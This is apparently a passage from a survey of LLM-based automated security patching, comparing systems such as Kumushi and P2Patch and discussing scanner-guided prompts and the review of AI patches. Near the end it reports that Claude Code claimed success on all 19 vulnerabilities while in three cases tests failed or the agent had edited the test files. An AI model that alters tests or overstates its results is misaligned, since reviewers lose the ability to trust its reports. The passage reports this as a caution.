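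1. A fuzzer varies the crashing input for 12 hours and keeps every variant that also crashes the program. Kumushi records which functions each variant runs, then adds the crash stack and any functions that CodeQL connects to it.
2. Kumushi scores these functions and keeps the top 20.
3. An agent reads the 20 functions and edits the code. It stops when a patch compiles, survives the original crashing input and passes the project's tests.

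The scoring groups related clues into families, so that several clues about the same event don't count as independent evidence. Each clue has a weight `w`, with the strongest first, and each family has a maximum score `c`:

```text
family score   = min(c, w1 + α × (w2 + w3 + ...))
function score = 1 − (1 − family score 1) × (1 − family score 2) × ...
```

In the paper's example, a program uses memory after releasing it. The function `do_close` appears in the records of where the program released the memory (0.90) and where it allocated it (0.65). These two clues belong to the same family, which scores 0.95 with `α` = 0.25 and a maximum of 0.95. The function is also on the crash stack, which scores 0.85, so its total is 1 − 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.9925. A function with clues from the first family alone cannot score above 0.95, so the ranking favours functions supported by different kinds of evidence.

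The researchers compared Kumushi with other systems that used the same model, GPT-5.2, on 178 vulnerabilities. They called a patch partial if it stopped the original crash and passed the tests, but the patched program still crashed on a variant found in 12 hours of fuzzing.

| System | No working patch | Partial patch | Passed every automated check | Mean model cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
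| PatchAgent | 13.5% | 14.6% | 71.9% | $0.16 |
| Codex | 2.2% | 11.8% | 86.0% | $0.86 |
| Kumushi | 1.7% | 12.9% | 85.4% | $4.02 |

By this measure, Kumushi was no better than Codex, an ordinary coding agent. Kumushi collected crashing variants of the original input in its first step but checked its patches only against the original. Replaying the variants too would probably catch many of its partial patches with little extra work, although an evaluator would then need different inputs for an independent test.

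Three human reviewers judged every patch that had passed the automated checks, without knowing which system had written it. They classed 129 of Kumushi's 152 patches (84.9%) and 119 of Codex's 153 (77.8%) as root-cause fixes, and the rest as symptom fixes. That difference is not statistically significant. But on the 144 bugs where both systems had a passing patch, the reviewers preferred Kumushi's 68 times and Codex's 39 times, a statistically significant difference.

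Kumushi produced ten more root-cause fixes than Codex, but reviewers found unrelated changes in 28.3% of its patches, compared with 21.6% of Codex's. Counting only root-cause fixes with no unrelated changes, Kumushi has 91 and Codex has 92. The ten extra fixes cost about $56 each in model use, not including the cost of fuzzing. Kumushi's prompt also included a few paragraphs of guidelines on what makes a good fix, which Codex didn't get, so some of the benefit may come from those guidelines.

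Two cases show why neither approach is always better. In libsndfile, a library for audio files, Codex identified the need to reject files with an inconsistent block size. After reading more code, it dropped most of that check and only limited the writes where the crash occurred. Kumushi ranked the function that reads the file's settings first and put the check there. On a bug in the mruby compiler, Codex did better because it wrote its own tool to inspect the compiled instructions. Kumushi could not trace the crash back to the compiler and patched the crash site.

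Kumushi needs a crash to start from, so it can't help with a client that accepts the wrong certificate or host key.

### Attacking each patch

P2Patch, the system that Iranmanesh and colleagues published in October 2026, also handles weaknesses that don't cause crashes. For Java programs it starts from a CodeQL data-flow finding, which makes it the closest of the tested methods to repair from scanner warnings. One agent attacks and another repairs:

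1. The attacking agent turns the finding into a working exploit. If three attempts fail, the system gives up on the repair.
2. The repairing agent edits the program until that exploit fails.
3. The attacking agent studies the patched program and looks for a different exploit of the same weakness.
4. If it finds one, the repairing agent has to block it along with the first exploit, and step 3 starts again. The system allows up to four such rounds.
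5. The system replays every exploit it has collected and checks that the program's normal behavior still works.

P2Patch differs from an ordinary repair loop mainly in step 4, where it adds a requirement whenever an attack succeeds. FDSP, the scanner-guided loop from an earlier section, keeps trying to satisfy the same scanner.

The researchers measured what share of their hidden attacks each patch blocked and averaged the shares across vulnerabilities. All three methods in the table used Claude Haiku 4.5.

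| Method | Attacks that the official fix blocks (101 vulnerabilities) | Attacks that the official fix misses (40 vulnerabilities) |
|---|---|---|
| One repair from the finding | 78.1% | 42.1% |
| Repair with one working exploit | 80.9% | 47.1% |
| Full P2Patch, with further attacks | 84.7% | 62.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the further attacks, which raised coverage for some vulnerabilities and lowered it for none. The benefit of the first exploit was too small to distinguish from chance. Seeing an exploit can also lead an agent to write a narrower repair. For one archive-extraction vulnerability, the agent that saw an exploit fixed only the path that the exploit used, while the agent that saw only the finding fixed more paths. The attacking agent then found no second exploit, so P2Patch kept the narrower patch.

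Tested against the attacks that the official fix blocks, P2Patch scored the same as a single repair on 81 of the 101 vulnerabilities, higher on 17 and lower on 3. The number of patches that blocked all of these attacks rose from 65 to 76. The mean cost per vulnerability rose from $0.45 to $2.09, so each additional patch that blocked them all cost about $15. Later rounds brought smaller gains than the first two, so a team with a tight budget could stop early.

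The choice of model matters at least as much as the method. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, full P2Patch cost $0.54 per vulnerability and blocked 82.1% of the first kind of attack and 60.8% of the second, which is better than a single repair by Haiku at nearly the same price. GLM 5.2 reached 92.1% and 79.5% for $2.43. GPT-5.6-luna cost $0.16, but reviewers rejected 26 of its patches, and it produced an acceptable repair for 66 of the 101 vulnerabilities.

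P2Patch would not fix the SSH script if the finding named only the password, because it attacks only the reported weakness. A team could tell the attacking agent to try to get the password by any route, but that would be a new experiment.

### Do more rounds help or harm?

Cheng (2026), in *Detect-Repair-Verify for Securing LLM-Generated Code*, compared one round of repair with up to two. Three versions of a course-management web application, in Python, JavaScript and PHP, failed 26 security tests before repair. For each failed test, a model read the test and some of the code, explained the problem and wrote a patch. Cheng then reran that test and all the functional tests. If the patch failed, the model could try once more, with the test results and any code it had been missing.

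| Model | Repaired after one round | Repaired after up to two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 8 of 26 | 17 of 26 |
| GLM-5 | 8 of 26 | 20 of 26 |

These counts exclude repairs that broke a functional test, which happened three times across the two models, always in the two-round version. On this evidence, a second round helps far more often than it harms.

But the experiment can't show whether a second round makes repairs more complete, because the model saw the test later used to judge its patch. A patch that blocked only the attack in that test would count as a success. The experiment also doesn't show why the second round helped. The model got another try, the results of the first one, and sometimes more code, and any of these could explain the gain.

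Repeated rounds were much less worthwhile in the scanner-guided experiments by Lunghi and colleagues. A plausible reason is that a re-scan shows only that the rule still matches, whereas a new exploit or a missing file gives the model information about the weakness itself. No study has compared these kinds of feedback on the same programs, so this explanation is a guess.

Adding agents is not a reliable substitute for better evidence. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on the same 19 Java vulnerabilities. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a team of specialised agents repaired 8, a single specialised agent 13, and Claude Code, a general coding agent, 16. With GPT-5, the team repaired 13 and the single agent 12. Claude Code used far more tokens than the specialised systems. The study counted a patch as correct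 if it stopped the supplied exploit and passed the functional tests, so some of these repairs could still be partial.

### Measures for scanner findings

A team that starts from scanner warnings does not need to build a system like P2Patch to change what it asks the model to do. The table shows five such changes applied to the SSH script.

| Measure | Does it bring the host key problem to light? | Main cost |
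|---|---|---|
| Send all of a file's findings together | Yes, if the host key rule is on | The model also gets the false alarms |
| Ask for a search for related cases | Only if the search covers every way to expose the password | More reports to check |
| Make the model fix or justify each finding | Only if the scanner reported it | Someone has to check the justifications |
| Replace risky calls with a shared safe function | Yes, if a rule flags direct calls | A larger change, and one mistake affects every caller |
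| Supply the host keys or CA file | No, but it makes a full repair possible | Someone has to obtain and update them |

**Sending findings together** has the best indirect support. In the 2023 experiment, Copilot Chat removed more weaknesses when the prompt included the scanner's warnings than when it only asked for a general fix. But the experiment didn't compare sending the warnings together with sending them one at a time. OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent Codex describes a related approach, in which a single run scans a code change, fixes the findings it can and lists the rest. Such a run may never report the host key line if that line is old and the scan covers only new changes. Sending more findings also gives a model more chances to follow bad advice, as happened with the BaxBench network setting.

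**A search for related cases** should often find something. *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, explains that most security flaws discovered each year are variants of known patterns. Sorting the results is the hard part. In a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, thousands of raw AI findings became 99 checked reports for six open-source projects, according to Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026). A search limited to one secret or one kind of call would produce fewer reports than a search of a whole project, but nobody has measured how many would be false.

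Adzerk's *auto security patch* is a working tool that already takes the **fix or justify** approach. It passes a finding, for example from Bandit, through seven stages run by Claude. It then either proposes a fix or recommends suppressing the warning or investigating further, and a person has to review the result in either case. Adzerk has published no results. CodeCureAgent, which makes a similar choice, sometimes suppressed real warnings. A written reason for each suppression would make such mistakes easier to spot but wouldn't prevent them.

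**A shared safe function** puts the whole protection in one place. For the backup script it could look like this:

```python
def open_ssh(host, **login):
    client = SSHClient()
    client.load_system_host_keys("/etc/backup/known_hosts")
    client.set_missing_host_key_policy(RejectPolicy)
    client.connect(host, **login)
    return client
```

The model then only has to replace one call with another, a kind of repair that models did well in Rashidi's test. The scanner also no longer has to recognise every unsafe policy, including custom ones like `LogUnknownKey`, because a rule can flag any use of `SSHClient` outside this function. Code that uses Paramiko's lower-level `Transport` class would need a separate rule. There seems to be no published test of whether shared functions reduce partial fixes.

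**Supplying the keys or certificates** helps because the model can't derive them from the code. In the user study *Closing the Gap* (2024), developers could not use 75% of an AI tool's proposed security fixes as they stood, because the fixes were not tailored to the code or didn't integrate with it. That supports giving a model more information about the project, although the tool is old and the study didn't test host keys or CA files. The administrator who supplies a key also has to replace it when the server's key changes, or the backups will stop.

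A prompt for the SSH script could combine several of these measures:

```text
Findings in backup.py: a hard-coded password, and B507 (unknown host keys accepted).
Only files.example.com may receive this password.
An administrator has verified the host key in /etc/backup/known_hosts.
Fix each finding, or explain why the code is safe as it is.
Then look for any other way this code could expose the password.
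For anything you leave open, give the line and what an attacker could do.
```

The second line matters most if the scanner missed the host key problem, because the model learns from it what the repair is supposed to protect. More general instructions are weaker. In its August guide, OpenSSF (2025) recommends giving coding assistants standing security instructions that are concise, specific and actionable. But when Sun and colleagues gave agents a general security reminder, the agents still copied some insecure code from elsewhere in the project.

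*Writing Fixes for Security Defects with AI Assistants* (2026), from the training company SecureFlag, advises developers to start from the full scanner finding and find the root cause, since the reported line may be only where the problem shows up. The advice is sensible but untested, and it depends on identifying the cause correctly. In the FLAWED study, a wrong explanation of the cause made repairs much worse.

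Some common prompts may make repairs less complete. Xu and colleagues used one that called for the "fewest lines of code possible", and OpenAI's calls for the smallest safe change. The smallest edit that clears a warning may be only a partial fix. A prompt could instead specify the smallest change that protects the password, which would still rule out unrelated cleanup.

### Reviewing the result

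In OpenSSF's guide to finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI (OpenSSF, 2026), Wheeler advises developers not to presume that an AI fix is complete, because it may cover only a special case, add a new vulnerability or break something that worked. Wheeler expects AI to do best when the repair is confined to one line or a few adjacent ones, and worst when it is complex or depends on local context. On PatchBench, for example, every agent failed the same 67 of the 213 tasks.

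Reviewers should also rerun the tests themselves. Claude Code reported success on all 19 vulnerabilities that Xu and colleagues gave it, but in three cases the patched program failed its functional tests or the agent had changed the test files.

Review can cost more than the repair. The Kumushi researchers put review time at about 16 minutes per patch. At $60 an hour, that is $16, or four times Kumushi's model cost. Wheeler also cites a warning from 1Password's researchers that judging a complex patch often takes as much understanding as writing a correct one.

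At that hourly rate, Kumushi would recover its extra model cost over Codex, excluding fuzzing, if it saved a reviewer a little over three minutes per bug. P2Patch would need to save less than two minutes per bug to recover its extra cost over a single repair. A more complete patch could easily save that much time by avoiding a second repair and review. But a longer patch with unrelated changes takes more time to read, and neither study measured whether its method saved reviewers time overall.
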